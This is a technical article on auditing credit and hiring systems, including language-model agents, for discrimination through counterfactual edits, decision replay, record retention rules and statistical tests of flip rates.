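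An auditor can catch the worst errors by writing down rules that every file must satisfy:

1. List the fields that depend on other fields, such as the debt-to-income percentage.
2. List the combinations that logic or law rules out, such as more years in a job than the applicant has been old enough to work.
3. After each edit, recalculate the dependent fields.
4. Discard any changed case that still breaks a rule.

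Skipping the recalculation can hide a real effect. The example scorecard uses income only through the debt-to-income percentage. If the auditor raises the monthly income of the woman in district A from $4,000 to $5,000 but leaves the percentage at 41%, her score stays at 4.5 and income appears not to matter. If the auditor also recalculates the percentage, it falls to 32.8%, and she scores 20.9 and gets the loan.

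Some rules link facts over time. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, note that someone who gains a degree must also get older. These rules take little computing, but someone who knows lending has to write them. They also exclude only impossible cases, so they would allow a 19-year-old with a near-perfect credit score and an income of $30,000 a month, though a lender might never see such an applicant.

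### Requiring closeness to real applicants

A stricter approach accepts only changed cases that resemble people in the data. FACE, the method of Poyiadzi and colleagues, looks for a route from a refused applicant to an approved one that passes only through well-populated territory:

1. Treat each past applicant as a point, and link any two who are within a set distance of each other.
2. Give each link a cost, which is its length multiplied by a penalty for sparse data around its midpoint.
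3. Remove links that stand for changes nobody could make.
4. Mark the applicants whom the model approves with enough confidence and who have plenty of others like them.
5. Find the cheapest chain of links from the refused applicant to a marked one.

The researchers' experiments used −log(density) as the penalty. A link through a region with a density of 0.05 then gets a penalty more than four times as large as an equally long link through a region with a density of 0.5. The chain always ends at a real record, so the result is at least as plausible as the archive.

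FACE was designed to give advice, so an auditor would have to adapt it. For example, the researchers suggest removing links between people of different sexes, which would prevent the auditor from testing for sex discrimination. They tried the method only on an invented dataset and on images of handwritten digits, where it turned a zero into an eight step by step. A simpler option is to estimate how common files like the changed case are, and discard the case if they are too rare.

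Comparing every pair of applicants takes a lot of memory. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) reports that a widely available version of FACE needs memory that grows with the square of the number of records, so the experiments used only a fraction of the data. An archive of 100,000 applicants would need a table with ten billion entries.

The more serious problem for a fairness audit is that a tight distance limit excludes people in sparse regions of the data, including any underrepresented population, as *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) notes. If a lender has discouraged well-paid Black people from applying for years, its archive will contain few of them. A filter based on that archive could then reject a changed case as implausible because it describes a well-paid Black applicant.

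### Letting the other facts change too

A causal model changes the protected attribute and then recalculates whatever depends on it, as in the earlier example of the woman returning from a career break. The computing is usually easy, but it is hard to get people to agree on which facts influence which others, and by how much.

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, give an invented lending example in which being a woman lowers both salary and bank balance. Their model turns a woman with a salary of $35,000 and a balance of about $7,000 into a man with a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852. The bank approves applicants whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds $225,000. Her total is about $70,000 and his is about $120,000, so the bank refuses both.

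If the causal model is wrong, the man it generates will be wrong too. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that there is no ground truth to check the model against, and treat it as a view that the people involved have agreed on. They don't require the generated man to resemble the men in the data, because they argue that a world without the disadvantage may rightly look different from the existing one. That is a reasonable moral position, but it doesn't make the lender's model any more reliable on a file unlike those in the data.

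Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, avoid causal assumptions by mapping one whole group onto another:

1. Choose a measure of how different two people are.
2. Pair each woman with a man so that the total difference across all pairs is as small as possible. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport map.
3. Run the model on both members of each pair.
4. Count the women who did worse than their counterparts and the women who did better.
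5. Rank the features by how much they differ within the pairs that got different results.

If the women's credit scores are 20 points lower than the men's across the scale, and nothing else differs, the map pairs a woman scoring 650 with a man scoring 670. Exact pairing is impractical for large datasets, so the researchers trained a neural network to approximate it. To see how much error this introduced, they mapped a group onto a second sample from the same population, where a perfect map with unlimited data would give no flips. They got 167 flips in one direction and 148 in the other.

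FlipTest can find unfairness that doesn't show up in group averages. In an invented hiring dataset, a model hired 27% of men and 30% of women. Of the 10,000 women, 715 did worse than their male counterparts and 1,215 did better. The women who did worse tended to have shorter hair, because the model used hair length to even out the hiring rates. On real law-school records, FlipTest gave similar results to a causal model from Kusner and colleagues. The causal model flipped 811 predictions and FlipTest flipped 835, all in the same direction, although FlipTest's flips tended to involve students with higher grades and test scores.

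The method can go wrong when the two groups are very different. The researchers used Chicago arrest data to compare Black and White people whom the city had rated as high-risk. The White group was small and young, so the map paired some older Black people with much younger White people. The model relied heavily on age and rated the White counterparts as riskier. Those flips came from the pairing and are little evidence of how race affected the older people's scores.

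### Comparing applicants in the archive

An auditor can also leave the files alone and look for real people to compare. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, automated a legal method called situation testing, which compares similar people who differ in a protected attribute. For a woman who suspects discrimination, it works like this:

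1. Find the k women in the archive who are most like her, ignoring sex.
2. Find the k men who are most like her.
3. Subtract the men's refusal rate from the women's.
4. Flag her case if the difference is larger than an agreed limit.

Suppose the lender refused 12 of the 15 most similar women and 6 of the 15 most similar men. The difference is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Alvarez and Ruggieri's formula for the lowest value consistent with the data, at the usual 5% significance level, is:

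Difference − 1.645 × √[(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 15] ≈ 0.13

This is above zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The method compares only real people and does not rerun the model. It is therefore not strictly a replay, but it can work even when the lender has retired the model.

It does need a large archive and a measure of similarity. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes an attempt by Lenders and Calders to learn such a measure from data. In *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used a causal network to help decide which records count as similar. When the archive holds few similar applicants, even the closest matches may differ a lot from the applicant being checked.

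Alvarez and Ruggieri's counterfactual version changes the second step. It uses a causal model to work out what the woman's file would have looked like if she had been a man, then finds the real men whose files are closest to that one. They tested both versions on 5,000 invented loan applicants, including 1,712 women. With groups of 15, ordinary situation testing flagged 55 women, and the counterfactual version flagged 288, including all 55.

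The extra cases come entirely from comparing the women with different men. For the women whom only the counterfactual version flagged, the ordinary method had chosen men who earned about as much, and the bank had refused 99% of those men. The counterfactual version chose men who earned over $10,000 more, and the bank had refused only 5% of them. The higher count is therefore an improvement only if the causal model is right. It was right for this dataset, because the researchers had built the disadvantage into the data themselves.

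They also applied an invented admission rule to real law-school applicants' grades and test scores. Changing the method raised the number of flagged applicants from 33 to 256 for race, but only from 77 to 78 for sex. The choice of method matters a great deal when the causal model gives the attribute a large effect on the other facts, but hardly at all when that effect is small.

The same records show why an auditor might need to change two attributes together. Alvarez and Ruggieri flagged 8 non-white women when they tested race and sex separately and required a difference on both, but 130 when they treated being a non-white woman as a single characteristic.

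### Names, letters and other free text

A loan file may contain payslips, bank statements and letters as well as numbers, and a hiring file is mostly prose. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) edits public CVs from 11 occupations, either by stating a demographic attribute at the top or by changing the candidate's name. The rest of the CV and the other candidates' scores stay the same. Stating the attribute makes it clear what the auditor changed, but many real CVs carry no such line. Changing the name is more natural but harder to interpret.

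Names convey class as well as race. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (2017), S. Michael Gaddis asked people to judge race from names. They were more likely to recognise a name as Black if it was given more often by less educated Black mothers (such as DaShawn or Tanisha) than if it was given more often by highly educated ones (such as Jalen or Nia). An auditor who picks the most recognisable names may therefore be testing for class bias too. Using several names for each race, from a range of class backgrounds, lets the auditor estimate the two effects separately.

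A new name can also contradict the rest of the file. If the auditor changes the surname on an application form but not on the payslips, a system that checks identity may refuse the application as suspected fraud. The auditor could easily mistake this for ethnic bias. Software can replace a name wherever it appears, but it will miss less direct signs of ethnicity, such as a reference letter that mentions the applicant's good work for a Polish parish club.

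A language model can rewrite the whole file so that the details agree. The rewriting may also alter the tone or make a weak letter more persuasive, so the auditor needs two new versions:

1. List the facts that must change and the facts that must stay the same.
2. Have the language model rewrite the file once with the original identity and once with the new one.
3. Check every amount, date and qualification in both versions against the list.
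4. Run the system on both versions and compare them with each other.

The difference in score between the original file and the rewritten version that keeps the identity measures the effect of the rewriting itself. If that difference is large, the auditor should fix the rewriting before drawing conclusions about identity. The prompt around the file also needs to be realistic, particularly in hiring tests.

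Reviewers who don't know which files were rewritten can then check the results. One group sees a mixture of real and rewritten files and tries to tell them apart. With 100 of each, guessing would get about 100 right, so a score of 130 would mean the rewriting had left visible traces. A second group rates the strength of each application with the names and other identity cues hidden, and should rate the two versions about equally. A third group says what background each file suggests, which shows whether the rewriting conveyed the intended one. These checks take time, and the reviewers need permission to read confidential files. Even if the files pass, the system under audit may react to patterns that no reviewer noticed.

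### One fact at a time, or a believable person

Replacing a parish club to fit the new name makes the file more believable, but it means the auditor has changed more than the name. All of these methods involve this trade-off. A minimal edit isolates one cause but may describe someone who could not exist, while a realistic edit changes several facts, so the auditor cannot immediately tell which one affected the outcome.

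Alvarez and Ruggieri's *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024) illustrates the choice with Clara, a researcher and mother whose university denied her tenure because she had published only 12 papers. Mike, who also published 12, didn't get tenure either, while Vincent got it with 18. Compared with Mike, Clara has no case. But if motherhood reduced her output by about six papers, Vincent may be the fairer comparison. Alvarez and Ruggieri say testers should stop relying solely on comparisons like the one with Mike, though they don't call either kind wrong.

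The best response to the dilemma is to run both kinds of edit and report their results separately. Suppose housing costs more outside district A, and archived applicants there who otherwise resemble the woman in the first example typically spend 43% of their income on debt payments, compared with her 41%.

| | Original record | Address only | Address and typical debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score of 655 | +27.5 | +27.5 | +27.5 |
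| Debt-to-income | −22 | −22 | −26 |
| 14 months in job | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| Address | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| Decision | Refused | Approved | Refused |

A lender that published only the last column could truthfully say that someone like her would have been refused anywhere, but this would be misleading because the higher debts hide half of an 8-point penalty. An auditor who published only the middle column would be right about the penalty, but readers might think that her neighbours across the boundary usually get loans.

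The realistic edit can also show an effect that the minimal one misses, as it did for the woman returning from a career break.

When the two results differ, the auditor can add the extra changes one by one to see where the difference comes from. On the example scorecard, the order doesn't matter because the points are added together. In a model where the effect of debt depends on the address, changing the address first can give a different breakdown from changing the debt first, so the auditor should try both orders and report the range.

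Critics who deny that race can change on its own will not accept the result of either edit as the effect of race. The realistic edit also gives the auditor more freedom, since someone has to decide that 43% is the typical figure. At 42%, the woman would have scored 10.5 and got the loan. The auditor should therefore decide on the adjustments, and the evidence for them, before running the system.

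## Keeping the record and rerunning the decision

After an auditor chooses a changed case, the lender has to run it through the system as it stood on the day of the original decision. This is easy for a formula but hard for software that gathers its own information, so the lender needs to decide what to keep before the first application arrives.

### What to store for three kinds of system

The example scorecard needs only four values and a formula. A machine-learning model usually uses features derived from raw data, such as the average share of the credit limit that an applicant used over the past six months. A language-model agent may read payslips, search the lender's policies and query a credit bureau before deciding.

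| | Scorecard | Machine-learning model | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the applicant | The values entered, plus the income and debt payments behind the percentage | The raw data and every derived feature | The application and documents, exactly as the model received them |
| The system | The formula and the cut-off | The trained model, the code that calculates the features, and the cut-off | The model version, instructions, settings, tool definitions, and the code that turns the model's text into a decision |
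| Information from elsewhere | The credit score on that date | The credit-bureau file on that date | Every lookup, with the exact request, the response and the time |
| The result | The points, the decision and any change by staff | The score, the decision and any change by staff | The full output, the decision and any change by staff |

An auditor could rerun the scorecard without knowing the applicant's income and debt payments, but would need those figures to recalculate the debt-to-income percentage after changing one of them.

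### What goes missing

Old credit-bureau data is easy to lose because the lender can always order a new report. Suppose the woman in district A has raised her credit score from 655 to 680 since her refusal. A rerun with the new score gives her 17 points instead of 4.5, and she gets the loan. An auditor who missed the change in her score would wrongly report that the lender had treated the same application in two ways. A lender that keeps the derived features but not the raw data has a smaller problem. The auditor can still rerun the decision with unchanged inputs, but cannot remove one late payment and see which features change.

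Companies that host language models retire old versions, and a lender that relied on a retired version can no longer rerun its decisions. Running the files through the successor model tests a different system. The auditor can still compare applicants in the archive with each other, as situation testing does.

An agent that searches the lender's policy documents relies on an index, a searchable store of their text. Suppose the lender stops counting short-term overtime as income and rebuilds the index. The same agent, with the same instructions, now finds the new policy and refuses an applicant it previously approved. Without a copy of the old index, an auditor could easily mistake the effect of the policy change for random variation in the model.

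If the record omits human overrides, a replay that works correctly will look faulty. Suppose a loan officer approved someone with 4.5 points and the lender stored only the approval. Every rerun would produce a refusal. Worse, nobody could check whether officers made such exceptions more often for some groups than for others. Pang and colleagues store the software's recommendation and the authorised decision as separate events, and link the decision to the person with the authority to make it.

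Some gaps in a record appear only when someone tries to replay the decision. The documentation for *Reckon*, an open-source format for decision records, describes two decisions by a rule-checking program that had identical inputs, rule versions and software versions but opposite outcomes. Nothing in the log explained why. In another test, three runs of an agent stored the same written rationale, but not all reached the same outcome, and the 12,286 bytes on file did not include the threshold that separated them. These are a developer's demonstrations and none involves a lender, but a lender could make the same mistake by storing the explanation "debts too high" without the cut-off.

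### Live reruns and frozen replays

An auditor can do a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again and gets today's answers, or a frozen replay, which uses the responses that the lender stored at the time. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, points out that the two methods test different things, because a live rerun mixes changes in the agent's behaviour with changes in the data it finds.

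A consistency audit normally needs a frozen rerun, because the auditor wants to change one fact and hold everything else constant. A live rerun is better for finding out whether the applicant would get a loan now, but it can have side effects, such as an extra inquiry on her credit file.

Pang and colleagues refine replay with a system that can reuse a stored response, query a read-only copy of the tool, or use a stand-in that returns a chosen result or failure. When nothing had changed since the original decision, all three methods gave the same outcome. When a budget or supplier record had changed, the stored response preserved the historical view, while the read-only copy showed the change. The stand-in reproduced the change's effect on the decision without touching the real system. An audit report is therefore incomplete if it doesn't state which method was used.

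When an auditor reruns a changed case, the agent is more likely to request data that the archive lacks than when the case is unchanged. Suppose the auditor moves an applicant out of district A, and the agent looks up job losses in her new district. The archive holds only the figures for district A. If the replay software returns those, it hides the effect the auditor wants to measure. If it returns an error, the agent may refuse her because the lookup failed, and the auditor may wrongly attribute the refusal to her change of address.

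Khatchadourian therefore calls for an explicit rule for unmatched calls, meaning requests for which the archive has no stored response. A workable rule for lending might look like this:

| The agent requests | What the replay supplies |
|---|---|
| The same credit report under the applicant's new surname | The stored report with the surname changed |
| Job losses in a district that was not in the original record | The figure from a dated copy of the source, or nothing if no copy exists |
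| A document that the original run never requested | Nothing |

When the replay supplies nothing, it should stop and mark the case unresolved. The auditor should publish the number of unresolved cases, because leaving them out without saying so could remove the edits that affect the agent most.

An unmatched call may also be a finding in itself. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* gives, as one example of disparate treatment, a lender that requires more documentation from a minority applicant than from a similar non-minority one. If an agent requests extra proof of income only when the file carries certain surnames, that difference matters even if every applicant gets the loan. But agents also vary their requests for no apparent reason, so the auditor needs to know how often requests differ when the same file is rerun unchanged.

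### What repeats when a financial agent runs again

The most detailed evidence on that question comes from a study that Khatchadourian released from IBM in January 2026 and later revised. He analysed 2,957 stored runs of AI models on two invented tasks, each with 50 cases and simulated tools. In compliance triage, the agent examines a transaction alert, then dismisses, investigates or escalates it. In data operations, the agent handles an error in financial data by fixing it automatically, escalating it or quarantining the record.

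The study covers 12 configurations, each of which is one model, reached through one provider, on one task. Models on local machines ran each case eight times and hosted models ran each case three times. Khatchadourian compared the runs in three ways: by the final decision, by the set of tools the agent used, and by the sequence in which it used them, including repeats. His measure is unanimity:

Unanimity = cases in which every run gave the same result ÷ all cases

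| Task and model | Runs per case | Same decision | Same tool set | Same tool sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compliance triage** | | | | |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68% | 88% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (44 cases) | 3 | 68% | 59% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72% | 98% | 44% |
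| Granite 3.3 (used no tools) | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Data operations** | | | | |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 94% | 76% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 (25 cases) | 3 | 64% | 36% | 20% |

On data operations, Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision in 84% of cases but its tool sequence in only 26%. In one case, it quarantined a record with a negative price in all three runs, but called the tool that escalates a case to a person only in the first. A lending agent that behaved like this could refuse two similar applicants and pass only one of their files to a loan officer, and an audit that compared only decisions would miss the difference.

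Comparing only the tools used would also miss some inconsistent decisions. In three compliance cases, GPT-OSS 20B used the same tools in the same order every time but did not always reach the same decision.

Unanimity also depends on how many times the auditor runs each case. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The chance that all k runs agree is:

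0.9^k + 0.1^k

This is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight with the same model, so the two 84% scores for decisions in the lower half of the table are not equivalent. If every case followed this simple two-answer pattern, a model that scored 84% over three runs, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, would score about 63% over eight. GPT-OSS 20B scored 84% over eight. The calculation is rough because real cases differ in how unsteady they are, but GPT-OSS was probably the steadier of the two.

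Khatchadourian reports several faults in his records that a lender's records could also have. When the software could not find a valid decision in a model's output, it filled in a default, "investigate" for compliance and "quarantine" for data operations. The logs do not distinguish defaults from real answers, so even the three matching quarantines in the negative-price case could be parsing failures. When decisions varied between runs, the software rewrote the logs and left the lists of tool outputs empty. For the Claude models, the logs recorded a temperature of zero, which should minimise randomness, but the request had never included a temperature setting.

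### Newer models and missing calls

The models in that study are no longer current. For *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 in July 2026, three times on each of 100 cases from the same two tasks. He kept complete results for 190 of the 200 model-case pairs, and this time measured the average share of runs that gave the most common result. Agreement on the decision was 95% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 94% for Claude Sonnet 5, but agreement on the full path, including the inputs and outputs of each tool call, was only 52% and 45%.

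The new decision figures are higher than Claude Sonnet 4's 84%, but they are not evidence that agents have become more repeatable, because the newer measure is more lenient. When two of three runs agree, the case scores zero under unanimity and two-thirds under the newer measure. Sonnet 4's 84% would be between 89% and 95% on the newer measure.

Some of the variation in paths is trivial, such as a reworded note to a colleague, but some of it changes the evidence. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated each time. But in one run it worded a search of past fixes differently and found nothing, while in the other two it found an entry summarising 50 earlier cases.

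Records can also agree closely and still be incomplete. Khatchadourian took the records of 48 runs by two small models and deleted either the first tool call or all of them. The damaged records still agreed perfectly with each other because the same calls were missing from every repeat. A check for required tools caught only half of the damaged records, since the tools were optional in the other cases. Comparing each record with a separate log that noted every call as it finished caught all of them. A lender would be wise to keep such a log, although the record and the log could still miss the same event.

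### Decision twins

Pang and colleagues proposed a more ambitious kind of record in September 2026. Their "digital twin" is a working copy of a decision process that has no power to act on the outside world. It links each decision to the evidence, rules, tool calls and authority behind it. A "replay contract" then fixes the conditions of the rerun:

- the decision, and the cut-off date for information about it
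- the knowledge, policies and people involved
- the agents, tools and model settings
- the environment in which the replay runs

The twin lists anything it could not hold constant, or had to replace, as a possible cause of a different result. In the cases of the retired model and the rebuilt index, an auditor could then at least see that the replay had used substitutes.

The researchers tested how much this extra information helps by planting changes in 30 records from a public log of travel permits, creating 300 test cases. In 90 of these, the right response was to report that there was not enough evidence to tell whether the change mattered. A program given only the links between recorded events recognised none of the 90. With the replay contract it recognised 60, and with the results of separate verification checks it recognised all 90. Because the researchers had planted the verification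 results as well as the faults, the perfect score shows that such information is valuable when a firm has it, but not how often a firm would have it. None of the 300 cases involved the most serious type of fault, and nobody appears to have tried the system on loans.

### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

A language model may give a different answer when rerun, even from a complete record. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the model gives each possible next word a probability and the software picks among them with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the software always picks the most probable word.

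The remaining variation comes largely from rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of addition can change a total. If totals are rounded to three significant figures, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch partly determines the method of calculation. Different methods add numbers in different orders, so an applicant's result can depend on how busy the server was.

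This can change a model's answers. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a standard server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school-level maths problems. When Pang and colleagues sent 100 cases five times each to two outside models, about 93% of DeepSeek's outputs and 98% of Kimi's matched the answer on record.

Engineers now know how to remove the rounding problem, and doing so slows models down less than it used to. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published methods that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the lab got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of one model, but the model ran considerably slower. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output could cut a server's total throughput by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower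 method. It proposes generating text quickly, checking it against a repeatable calculation and redoing any part that differs. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape, while *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and does not guarantee the same result at any other size.

Xin and colleagues keep most of the fast methods but stop the batch from influencing the choice between them. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as a standard server to produce each piece of text, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes built into two popular server programs. With a slowdown this small, a lender that runs its own model has little excuse for unrepeatable decisions. Repeatability is guaranteed only for the same model, server software, type of chip and settings, so the decision record has to include them all. A lender that rents a hosted model depends on the host to offer a repeatable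 mode.

Repeatable output can mislead auditors. A changed case is a new input, and even a meaningless edit, such as an extra space, may reverse a close decision. On a perfectly repeatable system, that accidental reversal would recur in every rerun and look like a real effect of whatever the auditor had changed.

### How long lenders must keep records

The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, part of Regulation B, requires a lender to keep a consumer's application, and any recorded information used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. The period for business credit is generally 12 months. A lender that learns it is under investigation for discrimination must keep the records until the matter ends. Lenders must also keep the methods and results of their own formal self-tests, which could include a replay audit, for 25 months.

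These periods are shorter than the time applicants have to sue. The U.S. Code allows most ECOA claims up to five years after the violation. If the lender refused the woman in district A in January 2027, it could delete her file after February 2029, but she could sue until January 2032. For almost three years, she might have a valid claim but no record to replay.

The rule also requires lenders to keep less than a replay needs. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* allows a lender that decides mechanically, using only the items entered into its system, to keep those items and discard the rest of the application. Those items are enough to rerun the example scorecard if the lender still has the formula. Neither the rule nor the comment mentions keeping the scoring model, though a model arguably counts as recorded information used in the evaluation. The exemption probably doesn't cover an agent that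 fetches its own information, because it uses more than the items entered. The CFPB's 2026 changes to Regulation B left this comment in place.

The EU AI Act instead sets logging rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness or screens job applicants. Article 12 requires that these systems can record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply or use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Banks keep the logs with the documentation that financial-services law already requires.

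As of December 2026, none of these logging duties applies yet. An amending regulation on EUR-Lex moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems, which includes employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. Systems already on the market by then don't have to meet the new requirements until their design changes significantly, so some lenders may not have to comply for years. Once the duties apply, a log of events still need not contain everything a replay requires, and six months is a short time for an applicant to discover that something went wrong.

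### The privacy cost of a complete archive

Records good enough to replay also put the people in them at risk. Bank statements can reveal an applicant's illnesses, religion and political donations, and a reference letter contains information about whoever wrote it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from keeping identifiable personal data for longer than their purpose requires, and the amended AI Act largely leaves it in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments extend the legal basis for some data processing to detect bias. This may help auditors, but it does not permit archiving every file indefinitely.

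Technical measures reduce the risk but weaken the audit somewhat. Pang and colleagues suggest access controls, retention limits and storing references to sensitive documents instead of copies. A lender could also keep only a hash of each document, a short code calculated from its contents. A hash can show that a document has changed, but nobody can rebuild the document from it. Replacing names with codes is safer for applicants, but a language model may respond differently to "Applicant 4471" than to a real name, so the unchanged rerun may no longer match the original.

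A sensible policy would keep records that reveal little about applicants for longer than sensitive ones. Formulas, instructions, feature code and old policy indexes contain little or nothing about applicants, so a lender could store them for the full five years with hardly any loss of privacy. The same is mostly true of trained models, although some can retain traces of their training data. After the required 25 months, a US lender could delete applicants' own files, except for a random sample kept for audits of the system.

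A sample would not help a refused applicant whose own file was deleted. The lender could let each applicant choose to have their file kept until the deadline for suing passes. Regulation B already gives a limited version of this choice to businesses with revenues above $1 million. A lender may normally discard its records on such a business after 60 days, but must keep them for 12 months if the business asks in writing within those 60 days.

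## Telling inconsistency from chance variation

Even with a complete record and a faithful replay, an auditor who runs a changed case once and gets a refusal cannot tell whether the change caused it. Decisions can vary between runs of the same case, and this variation can look just like bias.

### Flip rate, score shift and direction

The flip rate is the share of comparisons in which the changed case and the original get different decisions:

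Flip rate = (approvals lost + approvals gained) ÷ comparisons

Suppose an auditor changes the surname on 1,000 loan files. Thirty approvals become refusals and 10 refusals become approvals, so the flip rate is 4%. The rate would also be 4% if 20 decisions changed in each direction, but only the first result suggests that the new surname is a disadvantage. The auditor also needs the directional difference, which is approvals gained minus approvals lost, divided by the number of comparisons. It is −2 percentage points in the first case and zero in the second.

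Score shifts can go up or down too. If changing the surname raises the score by 5 points in half the files and lowers it by 5 points in the other half, the average shift is zero, but the average size of the shift is 5. Surnames belong on the no-effect list, so this system fails the audit even though the new surname is no disadvantage overall.

### Why one rerun misleads

Suppose a language model approves a particular file with probability p each time it runs, and approves the changed case with probability q. If the runs are independent:

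Chance that the two decisions differ = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

The first term is the chance of losing an approval and the second is the chance of gaining one. If p is 0.9 and the change has no effect, q is also 0.9:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18

So 18% of pairs disagree although the change did nothing. If the change lowers the approval probability to 0.7:

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34

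Now 34% of pairs disagree. The direction of the flips separates the two situations much more clearly than the flip rate does. Losses and gains are each 9% when there is no effect, but with an effect, losses rise to 27% and gains fall to 7%. The difference of 20 percentage points equals the fall in the approval probability.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, rearrange the formula to show what a flip rate consists of:

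Expected flip rate = average repeat variation of the two versions + (p − q)²

If a system reaches a given decision on a file with probability p, two runs of that file disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9 and 42% when it is 0.7. The average of these two rates is 30%. If p is 0.9 for one version of a file and 0.7 for the other, a run of each will disagree 34% of the time. The extra 4 points are the square of the 0.2 difference in p. A real effect of 10 percentage points would therefore add just one point to the flip rate, so it would be easy to miss.

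A change can affect decisions and still produce fewer flips than rerunning the original file does. If the change raises the approval probability from 0.7 to 0.9, the original and changed files get different decisions 34% of the time, but two runs of the original differ 42% of the time. An auditor who concluded from these rates that the change had no effect would miss a 20-point increase in the approval probability.

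To measure repeat variation, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a medical AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients. Pairs of runs disagreed 8.7% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The researchers had given the agent no criteria for advising caution, so some of that disagreement may reflect a vague question. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its rate. A lender therefore can't assume that a rate measured on another system applies to its own.

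### A procedure for testing an effect

1. Choose the files, the edits and the statistical test before running anything.
2. Add a sham edit that could not matter, such as a different application number.
3. Run the original, the changed case and the sham several times each, in random order, with nothing carried over between runs.
4. Estimate each version's approval probability by dividing its approvals by its runs.
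5. Subtract the original's probability from the changed case's, file by file, and test whether the differences lean in one direction.
6. Demand stronger evidence if the audit tests many facts.

The random order matters because a hosted model may change during the day. The sham edit catches a problem that repeated runs miss. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), an audit of models that answer multiple-choice questions, a second run with a different shuffle changed only 0.52% of 1.19 million decisions, but swapping the order of the answer options flipped 38% to 73% of decisions on some models.

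A small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues shows why auditors should rerun the original. When the researchers described four invented patients as Black women on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, 6 of 24 decisions changed. When they repeated the original description, 5 of 24 changed. They later found that they had reworded one prompt in the original version only, which contaminated some of the comparisons. Auditors should therefore check that the two versions match word for word except for the intended edit.

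For step 5, the simplest paired test is McNemar's, which needs only one run of each version of each file. It ignores files where both versions got the same decision. Suppose 100 files all behave like the one above, and 27 applicants are approved only in the original version and 7 only in the changed version. If the change had no effect, each of these 34 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 27 to 7 would then happen in about one in 1,200 audits.

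If the auditor has run each version several times, a permutation test makes better use of the data. The auditor calculates the difference in approval probability for each file and averages these differences, then reverses the sign of a random selection of them and recalculates the average. Repeating the last two steps thousands of times shows how often chance alone gives an average as large as the observed one. Both tests compare each file with itself, so differences between applicants' finances don't obscure the result.

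### Testing many facts or many groups

An audit may test 20 facts, such as surname, age and address. If none of them affects the decision and each test independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 20 and accepts only results that chance would produce less than 0.25% of the time. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and sets a limit of 0.25% for the strongest, 0.5% for the second, 0.75% for the third and so on. It then accepts every result down to the last one that meets its limit. This aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of accepted results on average.

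The choice of method can change the findings, so it belongs in step 1. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) audited AI agents on invented hiring, lending and medical cases, and four of its results survived the correction. Six would have survived under the original plan, which counted some overlapping data twice, and three under a stricter method.

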